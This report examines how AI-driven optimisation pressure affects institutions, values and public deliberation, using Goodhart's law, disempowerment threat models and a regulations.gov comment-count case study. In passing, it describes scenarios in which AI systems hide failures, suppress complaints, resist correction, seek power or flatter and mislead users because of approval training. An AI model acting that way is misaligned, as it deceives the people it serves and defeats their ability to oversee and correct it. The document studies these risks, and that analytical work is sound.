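# How optimisation pressure from advanced AI acts on institutions, values and public deliberation

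## What optimisation pressure is and how AI changes it

Optimisation pressure is a sustained push towards whatever scores best on some measure. A government that ranks schools by exam results puts this pressure on teaching, and an advertiser that pays by the click puts it on headlines. Exam results and clicks are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for things people care about but can't measure as easily, in this case learning and interest. A large society could hardly run without proxies, but they cause problems when the pressure is strong and the proxy differs slightly from what it stands for.

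The problem is older than computers. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells an example from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began planting timber trees at exact intervals, which made the wood easier to count. Timber output, profits and tax revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, and with it the birds, insects and leaf litter that kept the soil healthy. The forests sickened, and nobody noticed for several generations. Nobody had wanted to harm the forests, and for decades anyone who checked the timber figures would have concluded that the method worked.

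Optimisation pressure from AI has three sources. The technical source is training. Developers repeatedly adjust a model to score higher on some measure, and they get whatever scores well, which may not be what they intended. The economic source is use. People and firms apply AI to get the most out of existing rules, as when a company has a model search the tax code for every deduction. Here the model may be doing exactly what its user wants. The competitive source is selection. Firms, states, ideas and AI systems that win resources or users spread, and the others shrink. A practice can take over an industry this way even if hardly anyone in it would have chosen it.

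The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a reply under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* that easily measured goals are easier to pursue, so organisations that pursue them tend to outcompete the rest. He assumes that AI widens the difference in difficulty between these goals and ones that are hard to measure, but not that competition gets fiercer. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by DeepMind's safety team, summarises a scenario by Andrew Critch that puts more weight on competition itself. In it, companies that automate outgrow those that don't, and it hardly matters which company or type of job is automated first. Reforming one firm does little, because another takes its place.

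Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI has no purposes except those that companies and authorities set, and that talk of AI "agents" draws attention away from these organisations. Rehak supports this by describing language models as parrots that recombine word sequences, which is a poor description of the models of 2026. The point that companies and authorities are responsible does not depend on that description, and it fits the economic source of optimisation pressure well. It fits the technical source less well, because training can produce behaviour that no organisation chose or would have chosen.

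In this report, an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles together with the people who maintain it, such as a court, a tax office, a scientific journal or a market. Shared values are what the members of a group broadly treat as worth wanting, doing or protecting. Schmer-Galunder argues that such values arise in social practice, and that an engineer cannot simply infer them from behaviour as if they were fixed quantities. If that is right, a change in how people work, trade or talk can change their values without anyone arguing against the old ones. Public deliberation is the exchange of claims and reasons through which a public forms opinions on questions of common concern, whether in a parliament, a newspaper, an official consultation or a comment thread.

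### Goodhart's law, with numbers

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the problem with proxies. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the simplest case the proxy does not break, although both wordings suggest that it does.

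Suppose a funding agency has 100 research proposals and picks the one with the highest reviewer score, where each score is the proposal's true value plus an error. Suppose also that true value and error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 such draws, so the highest is on average 2.51 above the mean. The score is the sum of two such draws, so its spread is wider by a factor of √2 and the winning score averages about 3.55. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes on average half of the winning score, or about 1.77.

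If the agency searches 10,000 proposals instead, the winning score is about 5.45, according to a formula for the largest value in a normal sample from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The proposal's true value is about 2.72. Searching a hundred times as many proposals finds a better one, but it also widens the gap between the score and the true value from 1.77 to 2.72. An official who looked only at scores would think the improvement twice as large as it was. In both searches, the agency gets about 71 per cent of the value a perfect judge would have got from the same proposals.

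Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They prove that it also holds when true value and error are correlated normal variables, provided that true value varies more than the error. Among the very top scorers, the proxy's correlation with true value falls towards zero, yet the true value of the selected options keeps rising. Finding that a heavily used measure no longer predicts quality among the winners therefore does not by itself show that using it does harm.

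All this comfort depends on the shape of the error. Errors on a bell curve almost never reach six or seven standard deviations, so a very high score has to owe something to merit. Change one thing, and let one proposal in every 1,000 carry a glitch worth 20 extra points. Among 100 proposals a glitch turns up about one time in ten, and the winner's true value averages about 1.6. Among 10,000 there are around ten glitched proposals, one of them is practically certain to win, and the winner's true value averages about 1.1. The bigger search finds a worse proposal! (With glitches of a single size, a still larger search would begin to choose the best among the glitched ones and recover. A heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare, always has a bigger glitch further out.)

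El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the general case. If true value has a ceiling and the proxy's error follows an exponential distribution, optimising the proxy harder raises true value for a while and then has no further effect. They call this weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than true value has, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true value, so optimising further does damage. They call this strong Goodhart. For heavy-tailed errors, they offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, one should keep at least about the top half of the options, and picking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The proxy in the funding example has a correlation of 0.71, so the rule would not support any selection.

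Other work applies this to AI training. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, advises limiting optimisation when the error is heavy-tailed, but not when it is independent and light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn a reward that developers estimate from people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model, but if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, the model can still earn a very high reward without becoming more useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same drift in the choice among possible models, with over-optimisation increasingly favouring those with the largest gap between measure and goal.

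These theorems assume particular distributions. How often real proxies have heavy-tailed errors is an open question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on it.

The error in a proxy can arise by chance, but people can also create it deliberately. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The funding example with bell curves illustrates regressional Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, a relation that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. In causal Goodhart, someone raises a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Adversarial Goodhart is gaming, in which someone who knows the proxy works to raise it without supplying the value. Applicants with the weakest proposals have the most to gain from gaming, so the error becomes largest where true value is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case with this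 structure, in which large errors tend to accompany low true value. As the proxy rises, expected true value falls towards its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a somewhat thinner tail, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

### What AI adds

AI reduces the labour needed to search through many options. Moving from 100 candidates to 10,000, as in the funding example, used to take a hundred times the work. Now a campaign can have a model write thousands of versions of a message and keep the one that moves opinion most. Whether that brings the campaign to 2.72 or to 1.1 depends on the error in its proxy, and the campaign will rarely know the shape of that error beforehand. AI also helps more with goals that can be tested quickly. A campaign can find a message that wins a vote this week by trial and error, but it has no quick way to test whether voters ended up with an opinion they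 would stand by in ten years.

AI also makes text quick and easy to produce. Many institutions treat effort as a sign of seriousness. Someone who writes a four-page objection to a planning decision, for example, presumably cares about it. That inference relied on friction, which is the time, skill or money that an action requires. When a model writes the four pages in seconds, the institution can infer little about the sender from their length.

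AI can also find loopholes faster than institutions can close them. People repair bad proxies by changing rules, closing loopholes and applying common sense, which is a large part of why a world full of bad proxies works as well as it does. But a legislature or standards body may take a year to make a repair, and an automated search can find the next loophole within hours.

Finally, AI means fewer people need to take part in an institution's work. Clerks, journalists and junior employees have always been able to refuse, leak, or quietly interpret a silly target sensibly. More broadly, economies and states have tended to serve people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and participation. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people lose influence as AI removes that need.

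AI systems can also alter the thing they measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommender whose suggestions shift its user's preferences, and find strong Goodhart even in this model. Developers who test a system on past data would miss this effect, because the system cannot change that data.

Agencies can use the same AI tools to audit submissions, check claims, or measure what was previously too expensive to measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest that a combination of several proxies may be more robust than any one of them. The four changes therefore help identify what to examine in a given institution, but they don't determine whether pressure will outpace repair there.

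### Aligned with whom

The economic and competitive sources of optimisation pressure would remain even if developers fixed every technical flaw and each AI system did what its operator wanted. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment that are often conflated. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effect on others, and social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

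Their example is a man called Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. The same software could involve either of two failures, depending on what Mark wants. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. If he knowingly carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social.

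The second case involves what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who never agreed to it and aren't compensated. Direct alignment does not remove externalities and can enlarge them. For example, a developer might ask a model to file every objection the law allows against a rival's building application. If the model does this well, the planning office loses staff time and other applicants face delays. A more capable and more obedient model would make both problems worse. Better engineering won't help here, so Korinek and Balwit turn to governance. They propose enforcing existing norms on those who develop and operate AI, and writing new norms for the systems themselves.

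Social alignment poses its own difficulty because society has no single set of goals. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method short of dictatorship turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social one. They therefore adopt a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it does not contradict the choices on which society broadly agrees. This standard does not cover questions on which people disagree. People have to settle those through institutions and public argument, which are also under optimisation pressure.

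### Is "you get what you measure" a threat of its own?

Christiano called one catastrophic outcome of this pressure "you get what you measure". As *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises it, AI has a huge advantage at pursuing easily measured goals, people patch the proxies for a while, the patches fall further behind, and eventually human values no longer shape society's direction. Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate route to catastrophe or a case of power-seeking, the worry that AI systems with the wrong goals will gather influence and resist correction because influence helps with almost any goal.

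The argument for filing it there is that a society that depends on AI has a reason to keep AI, but no reason to keep a bad version of it. YouTube's recommender, for example, first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it. Unless something actively resists such changes, it is unclear why people would fail to make them for decades. DeepMind's reviewers list this as a weakness of the scenario without power-seeking, and add that AI may improve human reasoning enough to keep the proxies acceptable. They also report that Christiano's follow-up comments suggest the scenario included power-seeking from the start. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about, but does not call any of the objections decisive.

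Those who treat optimisation pressure as a separate threat reply that it requires fewer assumptions than a scenario in which an AI has ambitions of its own. Training on human approval already rewards answers that mislead the people giving the approval, even if nothing in the system plans to mislead them. Firms then keep the systems that make money, including any that do so by misleading people, so selection can produce the results that the other scenario attributes to an AI's ambitions. The reviewers grant that examples of the problem already exist in scientific publishing and on social media, which they cannot say of some rival scenarios. Fixing the problem requires a press that can report it and a government that can act on it, but in the pessimistic scenario people lose effective control of both before they agree that anything is wrong.

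The argument from repair seems stronger so far for extinction or a permanent loss of control, because the scenario without power-seeking still lacks an explanation of why correction would fail everywhere and permanently. Lesser harms can happen without such a complete failure. The German foresters had no opponent and every reason to correct their mistake, but the damage still took generations to show.

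## Finding the points where pressure acts

The claim that AI puts pressure on democracy is too broad to check. An analyst first has to break it into pressure points, which are places where optimisation can change an institution, a set of values or a public discussion through a separate channel. Two existing frameworks help with a first list. One traces information from the public into government and back, and the other divides society into economy, culture and state.

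### The governance loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) treats governing institutions as systems that process information in three stages. At the input stage, people send demands and information to institutions by voting, petitioning, suing, protesting or commenting on proposed rules. At the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies weigh this input and decide. At the feedback stage, they announce and explain their decisions, and people use what they learn to object or to decide what to ask for next. The stages connect only if input affects decisions and people understand the explanations well enough to contest them.

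The draft describes seven ways in which AI could weaken this loop.

| Failure mode | What happens | Main place in the loop | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, and public debate draws on a narrower range of framings and arguments | Input | Current alignment methods cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that adapt to each user and aim to please harden the views the user already holds | Input | Current alignment methods cause it |
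| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap submissions exceed what agency staff can read and decide | Processing | Persists however well models are aligned |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check and correct | Processing | Persists however well models are aligned |
| Unauditable authority | Citizens cannot examine how an AI system reached a decision, and regulators cannot reconstruct what a firm did | Feedback | Model limitations make it worse |
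| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI also import the developer's rules about acceptable answers | Processing and feedback | Current alignment methods cause it |
| Power concentration | AI replaces people's work and cooperation, so institutions have less reason to respond to them | Across the loop | Persists however well models are aligned |

The placements are approximate, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the three stages a simplification. Congestion, for example, begins at the input stage but does its damage during processing. An epistemic flood burdens journalists and platforms as well as agencies, and much of it therefore happens outside government.

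The last column suggests who could fix each problem. Congestion, flooding and the concentration of power come from cost and scale, so better training would not remove them. Homogenisation, reinforcement and normative centralisation are side effects of training models to be safe and pleasing. Developers reward answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, which narrows the range of ideas a model expresses and encourages it to flatter. Normative centralisation can occur even when a model follows its developer's rules perfectly, because the government using it may have different values. Technical research could partly address unauditable authority by narrowing any gap between a model's displayed reasoning and the process that produced its answer. It would not help with the large number of decisions, or with trade secrets that keep auditors out.

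Two of these labels are easy to read too broadly. "However well models are aligned" refers to direct alignment, in Korinek and Balwit's sense. A socially aligned system would by definition take an overwhelmed office into account, although a model that sees one request at a time would have little way to detect that the office was overwhelmed. "Alignment methods cause it" refers to today's methods. According to the draft, training that discourages flattery should reduce belief reinforcement, so alignment need not harden beliefs.

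### Economy, culture and state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) divide society into the economy, culture and states, and argue that all three serve people partly because they depend on people. They chose these domains as enough to support that argument, not as a complete list, and mention research and law as further domains that overlap with the three.

This division covers markets and private values, which the governance loop handles poorly. Suppose someone gradually stops seeing friends because an AI companion is more patient. Something they value may have changed, though they have made no demand of any institution and no institution has made a decision. Or suppose a firm hands its purchasing to AI systems, which then favour suppliers whose data they can read easily. The division places the first change under culture and the second under economy from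 the start, while the loop includes either one only once it affects politics.

The drawback is that the domains are very large. A tax office, a criminal court and an electoral register all belong to the state, but different people would try to influence them, by different routes. A single channel can also belong to all three domains. A news feed that ranks stories by engagement is a business, a part of culture and an influence on voters, so an analyst who works through the domains one at a time may record it three times.

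Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that the work on gradual disempowerment traces the overall course of events, while their own identifies the mechanisms inside institutions. Their seventh failure mode, power concentration, doesn't quite fit that division, because it covers people's economic, ideological, political and military leverage, which amounts to a second framework inside one category of the first. The domains are most useful for catching large omissions, and the loop is most useful for locating an effect within a particular public institution.

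### A record for each candidate

Neither framework includes a way to tell whether a candidate is real. For that, an analyst can answer the same seven questions about each one:

1. Who optimises? This may be a campaign, a firm or a training process that gains from a higher score. If there is nobody, the proxy may be faulty, but it is not under pressure.
2. For which proxy? The answer should be something that can go up or down, such as a count, a ranking or a rating.
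3. Through which channel? A channel is a specific route, such as a web form, a news feed or a purchasing contract.
4. What used to limit it? Common limits are labour, skill, law, reputation and the plain fact that few people knew about the loophole.
5. What does the institution infer from the signal?
6. Who could push back? They need the authority to change something and a way of noticing that they should.
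7. What observation would show that nothing is happening? The analyst should write this down before looking at the data.

The fourth answer shows what AI contributes. If the old limit was the labour of writing letters, AI probably loosens it, but if it was a law that still holds, AI may change very little. The seventh answer protects against treating every result as confirmation, such as by counting a rise in comments as evidence of flooding and a fall as evidence that people have given up.

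An analyst cannot answer the third question from many lists of AI risks, because they name harms instead of channels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes a category for power centralisation and unfairly distributed benefits, which is an outcome, and another for risks from interacting AI systems, which it explains through mechanisms such as selection pressure. Experts can reasonably rank such a list by seriousness, but an analyst who starts from "loss of public trust" will struggle to answer the first question, since hardly anyone is trying to maximise distrust and a dozen channels could produce it.

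### One point or two

How similar two effects look is not a reliable guide to whether they share a cause or need separate responses. One test is to consider what would happen if the channel producing one effect were completely blocked while everything else carried on. If each effect would remain with the other's channel blocked, pressure is acting at two separate points.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example that suits this test. A public consultation could have identity checks so strict that nobody can submit under a false name. If most people now write with AI, the agency may still misread their comments by mistaking polish for effort, even if it can read them all. An agency that ignored polish could still receive more comments than its staff could handle. Overload and misreading are therefore separate points of pressure, even though easily produced text causes both.

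If blocking the first channel removes the second effect, but blocking the second channel leaves the first effect in place, then the second effect is a consequence of the first and should not have its own entry.

The seven failure modes fail the test in one place, the ideological part of power concentration. This part consists partly of homogenised and reinforced beliefs, and the draft refers back to its sections on both. Blocking those two channels would remove much of it, leaving mainly deliberate persuasion by AI. The overlap does no harm in a discussion of how the failures interact, but treating the seven as independent threats counts some of the same channels twice.

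### The comment counter on regulations.gov

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must generally invite comments and consider them. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), by the Administrative Conference of the United States, explains that courts also expect the agency to answer any comment that raises a significant issue. Many agencies collect comments through regulations.gov, a website run by the General Services Administration (GSA). Each proposal has a public file, called a docket, with a running total of comments received.

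Until September 2026, anyone could raise a docket's comment total on Regulations.gov by typing in a number. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that a person who attached a file to a comment could tick a box to say that the file contained comments from several people or organisations. The person then entered how many, which could be any number from 1 to 999,999, and the form added it to the docket's total. Their original post, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), reports a test on a Bureau of Land Management docket that showed 310 comments on the morning of 16 July. They submitted one comment that claimed to represent 999,999 entities, and the next day the docket showed more than a million.

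Another docket had made them suspicious. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed new rules for federal grants, and when the comment period closed on 13 July, the docket's counter stood at 496,769. McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter, gave this as the number of comments received, as did the Environmental Protection Network, which opposed the rules, in *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026). By October, OMB had posted 164,654 comments.

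The gap of about 332,000 does not prove that anyone lied. Agencies hold back some comments for review, and some agencies post only one copy of a letter that thousands of people sent. The Environmental Protection Agency's docket on its water rule showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, and mass letters probably explain most of that difference. The July post's guess at the true total for the grants rule, close to the 50,000 or so comments then online, was too low. Public interest was high, and Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* found that form letters made up only about 16 per cent of the comments it analysed.

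#### Filling in the record

Campaign organisations are probably the optimisers. *Public Pressure*, a book chapter on why agencies sometimes get so much mail, finds that lobbying efforts mobilise nearly all comments, often to attract attention and build strength for later fights. The proxy for public concern is the comment count, which went from the number field to the counter and then into news stories.

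Yet nobody has shown that a campaign inflated the count on the grants rule. The oddest total that Marcum and Haddad found is for a maintenance order on a single Airbus Canada aircraft model, with 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. A campaign about that order seems unlikely, and a typing error or a prank would explain the total at least as well. The proxy was easy to manipulate, but there is little evidence of sustained pressure on it.

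Obscurity and concern for reputation seem to have limited abuse. The explanation of the count was several clicks deep in a help page. In a reply under *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, a reader describes auditing every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and finding that only submitters who were not legitimate organisations had inflated their numbers. In the reader's view, groups with a reputation to protect do not want an agency they are lobbying to catch them lying.

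Officially, agencies infer nothing from the total. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB official quoted in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026), said that comment periods are "not a plebiscite" and that no administration lets the totals affect its final decision. What agencies do use is the content. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies and traced what happened to their arguments. Among comments that they matched to provisions an agency later changed, 11 per cent had supplied wording that the agency used. For newly added provisions the figure was 26 per cent. (A language model did the labelling, and human reviewers upheld about 80 per cent of a sample of these labels.)

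So the counter mainly misled reporters, campaigners and their readers. The false number entered through an agency's input channel, but its effect was on the public argument about the rule. An analyst who filed it under "input" and looked for distorted regulations would probably have found none. The case doesn't fit congested bureaucracy either, because a single submission was enough and it overwhelmed nobody.

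GSA used its authority to push back. It removed the question from the form on 4 September, about seven weeks after the test, and on 10 September it changed the counter's description to say that the total includes unpublished comments. Marcum and Haddad do not know whether their post prompted the change. GSA left the old totals in place, so the test docket still showed more than a million comments in October.

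If nobody were abusing the field, the received and posted totals would roughly agree, except where an agency could explain the difference. Marcum and Haddad compared the totals for a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods closed between January 2025 and early September 2026, and found that most roughly agreed. Large gaps are also easy to spot, because most proposed rules attract little interest. In every year from 2005 to 2020, most drew fewer than ten comments, according to *Supplementary Figures*, which accompanies the chapter on agency mail.

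Self-declared totals, mass campaigns and false names are three separate points where pressure acts. GSA's repair also tested this in practice, since it blocked one channel and organised campaigns continued. The docket on residency rules for the 2030 census kept receiving campaign comments at a very high rate, while the gap between its received and posted totals stayed fairly steady. The repair also doesn't address comments filed in other people's names. *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), from the congressional audit office GAO, surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies. Depending on the agency, between 5 and 30 per cent said they had not made the comment.

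Separate points can still affect each other. The reader who had audited the attachments opposed removing the field, because organisations that want a high count will now tell each supporter to submit separately. That would make participation harder and leave officials with more to sort. In 2021 the Administrative Conference had advised agencies to welcome one submission with many signatures in place of many identical ones. The reader proposed keeping bulk submissions but restricting them to registered organisations, which would have preserved the limit that reputation provided.

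### What cheap agents would add

Exploiting this weakness did not require AI. One person typed a number into a form, and could have done so just as easily ten years earlier. Related weaknesses are also old. GAO's survey covered comments from 2013 to 2017, and the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, many from mass campaigns. After the 2020 election, activists tied up staff in Maricopa County, Arizona, with public-records requests. An analyst who blames AI for such cases will recommend controls on AI instead of changes to the form.

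Agents could still have made the counter worse. Anyone who opens a comment claiming to represent 999,999 people can see that the claim is absurd, but a thousand submissions claiming 332 people each would have produced a gap as large as the one on the grants docket without any entry standing out. Agents could also look for other fields that affect public numbers by trying every box on every government form and checking the next day whether a number had changed.

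Agents would have a larger effect on the channel that remains. Suppose a person needs five minutes to write and submit a short comment. Producing 332,000 separately would take about 27,700 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. The number field let one person enter a false total without doing that work. Agents could drastically reduce the work needed to produce actual comments, each worded differently, which would make the software that agencies use to group near-identical letters less effective. Other limits remain. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, lists a reCAPTCHA test, meant to tell humans from software, among the steps for commenting. An analyst would need to find out how well the test stops current agents before relying on it.

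Spangher and colleagues had several models comment on proposals from 558 dockets and compared the results with what people had written. In style and framing, 65 to 82 per cent of the models' features matched those of human commenters, but only 18 to 30 per cent of their claims did. Officials who read for substance might therefore gain little from unguided model output and could discount it, which would limit its influence on the rules themselves. This is weak reassurance about a determined campaign, which can supply its own arguments, use the model only for the writing, and pay for better tools. The models tested were also GPT-5 and older or smaller ones, well behind those of late 2026. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that sophisticated parties will spend more on AI than ordinary commenters and use it more skilfully.

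A dispute in California shows how hard it can be to establish what AI contributed. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report reprinted by Government Technology, describes more than 20,000 messages to a regional air regulator opposing fees on gas appliances. They were sent through a platform that advertises AI tools for writing individual letters. The regulator's board, which rarely gets more than a handful of comments on an item, rejected the fees 7 to 5, and insiders thought the messages had almost certainly mattered. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action, and the report says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The company behind the platform denies fabricating messages with AI or sending any without consent. The evidence is too weak to be sure of either claim in the headline, that AI generated the comments or that they swayed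 the decision.

The regulator's staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. That is far too few replies to estimate a rate, but asking senders suits this channel better than comparing the number of comments received with the number posted. An agency would post comments written by agents along with all the others, so the two totals would match. To show that nothing was happening, an analyst would need a larger survey, like GAO's, and nearly everyone would have to confirm sending the comment that carried their name. Even that would not settle whether the comments showed what the senders knew or cared about.

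## Analysing competition that rewards replacing people

Competition can remake an institution without anyone intending it to, whereas people inflate comment counts deliberately. The best-known argument that AI will make this happen across whole societies is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues. The evidence for its parts varies a lot, so it helps to consider them separately.

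### The argument in four steps

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for most of what people contribute, including judgement and management.
3. Firms and states that decline to make the substitution lose ground to rivals that make it.
4. The need for people therefore shrinks, and so does whatever part of their good treatment rested on it.

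The conclusion is that people lose influence over the economy and the state, possibly for good, although no AI system has seized anything.

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because people are useful to them. It works alongside explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. A government may build schools both because parents vote and because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did the work instead, only the first reason would remain. Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's economies and states serve people to some degree and could come to do so much less. They do not claim that these systems are just.

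Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recall that real wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. The new factories needed workers throughout this period, but the workers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Implicit alignment therefore depends on people being hard to replace and able to withhold what they supply, as well as useful. AI could weaken this alignment well before making anyone useless.

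#### Firms

An insurer might let a model draft claim decisions, then let it settle small claims alone. At each step, the staff who check the work account for a larger share of the delay and cost. A rival that drops these checks can offer lower premiums. The insurer must then drop its checks too or lose customers, even if its managers would rather keep the staff. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to management, where a company that insists on human oversight falls behind companies that cede control to AI. Workers who are replaced lose their wages, and with them some of their influence over what the economy produces.

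Competition that rewards replacing people could lead to relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of economic decisions, though they may grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land or energy. The argument for relative disempowerment is much easier to make, because absolute disempowerment requires stronger assumptions, including that nobody redistributes enough income to prevent it.

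#### States

For a state, much of the need for people comes through revenue. Taxes on labour are the largest source of government income, according to Irwin and colleagues, who propose taxing AI use as a partial replacement. They reproduce a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε describes how readily the tax base shrinks when rates rise. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share in the United States at about 60 per cent. With ε at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling is then about 46 per cent of GDP. If labour's share fell to 20 per cent, the ceiling would be 18 per cent, and if it fell to 5 per cent, the ceiling would be just under 5 per cent. In that last case, the government would need another source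 of revenue, presumably taxes on AI profits.

States also need people who will carry out orders. A government that wants to break up a protest needs police who are willing to do it, and a general strike works because the trains can't run without workers. AI systems that could police protests and run trains would remove both of these informal checks on state power.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI revenue with a "rentier" state, which gets its money from a resource such as oil and so has less reason to bargain with its residents. The comparison better supports the claim that people would lose political representation than the claim that they would become poor, because several Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with generous services but give them very little say in government.

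*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's August 2026 defence of markets under democratic government, sets out limits to the comparison with rentier states. It cites the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose account of the rentier state requires the income to come from abroad and only a few residents to be involved in earning it. Beblawi wrote that an internal rent, even a substantial one, "is not sufficient". In the typical case the state also owns the oil, whereas a government that taxes AI companies at home depends on their owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Norway, moreover, has great oil wealth, yet its government remains responsive to voters.

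These are good reasons not to apply the comparison wholesale. A small country that hosted data centres and sold their output abroad would fit Beblawi's account much better than the United States. Norway shows that resource income need not ruin a democracy, but its democracy was well established before the oil. It also still needs its people to work and pay tax, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that could do without them.

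### Forerunners from 2019 and 2021

The hypothesis grew out of two earlier scenarios, both of which focus more on what AI systems do than on whether people are still needed. The first is Paul Christiano's "you get what you measure", from 2019. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) illustrates it with systems trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls at first, so governments train fewer people to do police work, and going back becomes expensive. Later the systems keep the figure low by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and eventually they may resist attempts to change them.

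In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other. Each is good at its own business, but together they outgrow people's ability to regulate them and keep expanding at people's expense. Kulveit and colleagues kept Critch's emphasis on competition and added an explanation of why institutions had served people until then. They also extended the argument to states and culture, and to how losses in one area could deepen losses in another. Their argument can therefore hold even if no system ever deceives or resists anyone.

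### How fast selection works

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that holdouts lose ground. Suppose that firms which replace people produce 1 per cent of an industry's output, and that their output grows by a factor of r each year relative to that of other firms. The ratio of their output to the rest starts at 1 to 99, so they produce half the industry's output once that ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln r years.

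| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 94 | 188 |
| 20% | 13 | 25 | 50 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 23 |

With a 5 per cent advantage, the adopters still have only 2.6 per cent of the industry after twenty years, and someone looking at the figures then might reasonably conclude that little was happening. With a 50 per cent advantage, the whole change happens within one career. Whether selection matters therefore depends largely on the size of the advantage, after subtracting the costs of errors, lawsuits and customers who wanted to talk to a person.

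Adopters' share of the industry can also rise because firms copy each other. If a tenth of the remaining holdouts converted every year, adopters would have half the industry in under seven years, even if they grew no faster than other firms. Copying can also spread a bad practice, since managers may imitate a competitor before anyone knows whether its methods are profitable. The table measures the output of firms that replace some people, not how many people those firms still employ.

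A rule that removes the advantage sets r to 1, so the adopters' share stays constant. A rule that only cuts the advantage from 50 per cent to 5 per cent delays the halfway point from year 11 to year 94, which may leave plenty of time to find a better solution. Either rule has to bind every competitor.

#### Japan's restriction of firearms

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns kept such a rule for a long time. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how firearms technology largely disappeared from the country, while a social order dominated by samurai lasted for more than 200 years. "Largely disappeared" is a little strong, since farmers kept guns to drive off animals. Firearms would have threatened the samurai order. A lord needed guns mainly when other lords had them, and the shogunate was powerful enough to restrict all the lords at once. It also limited contact with foreigners, so the rule covered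 nearly every rival who mattered.

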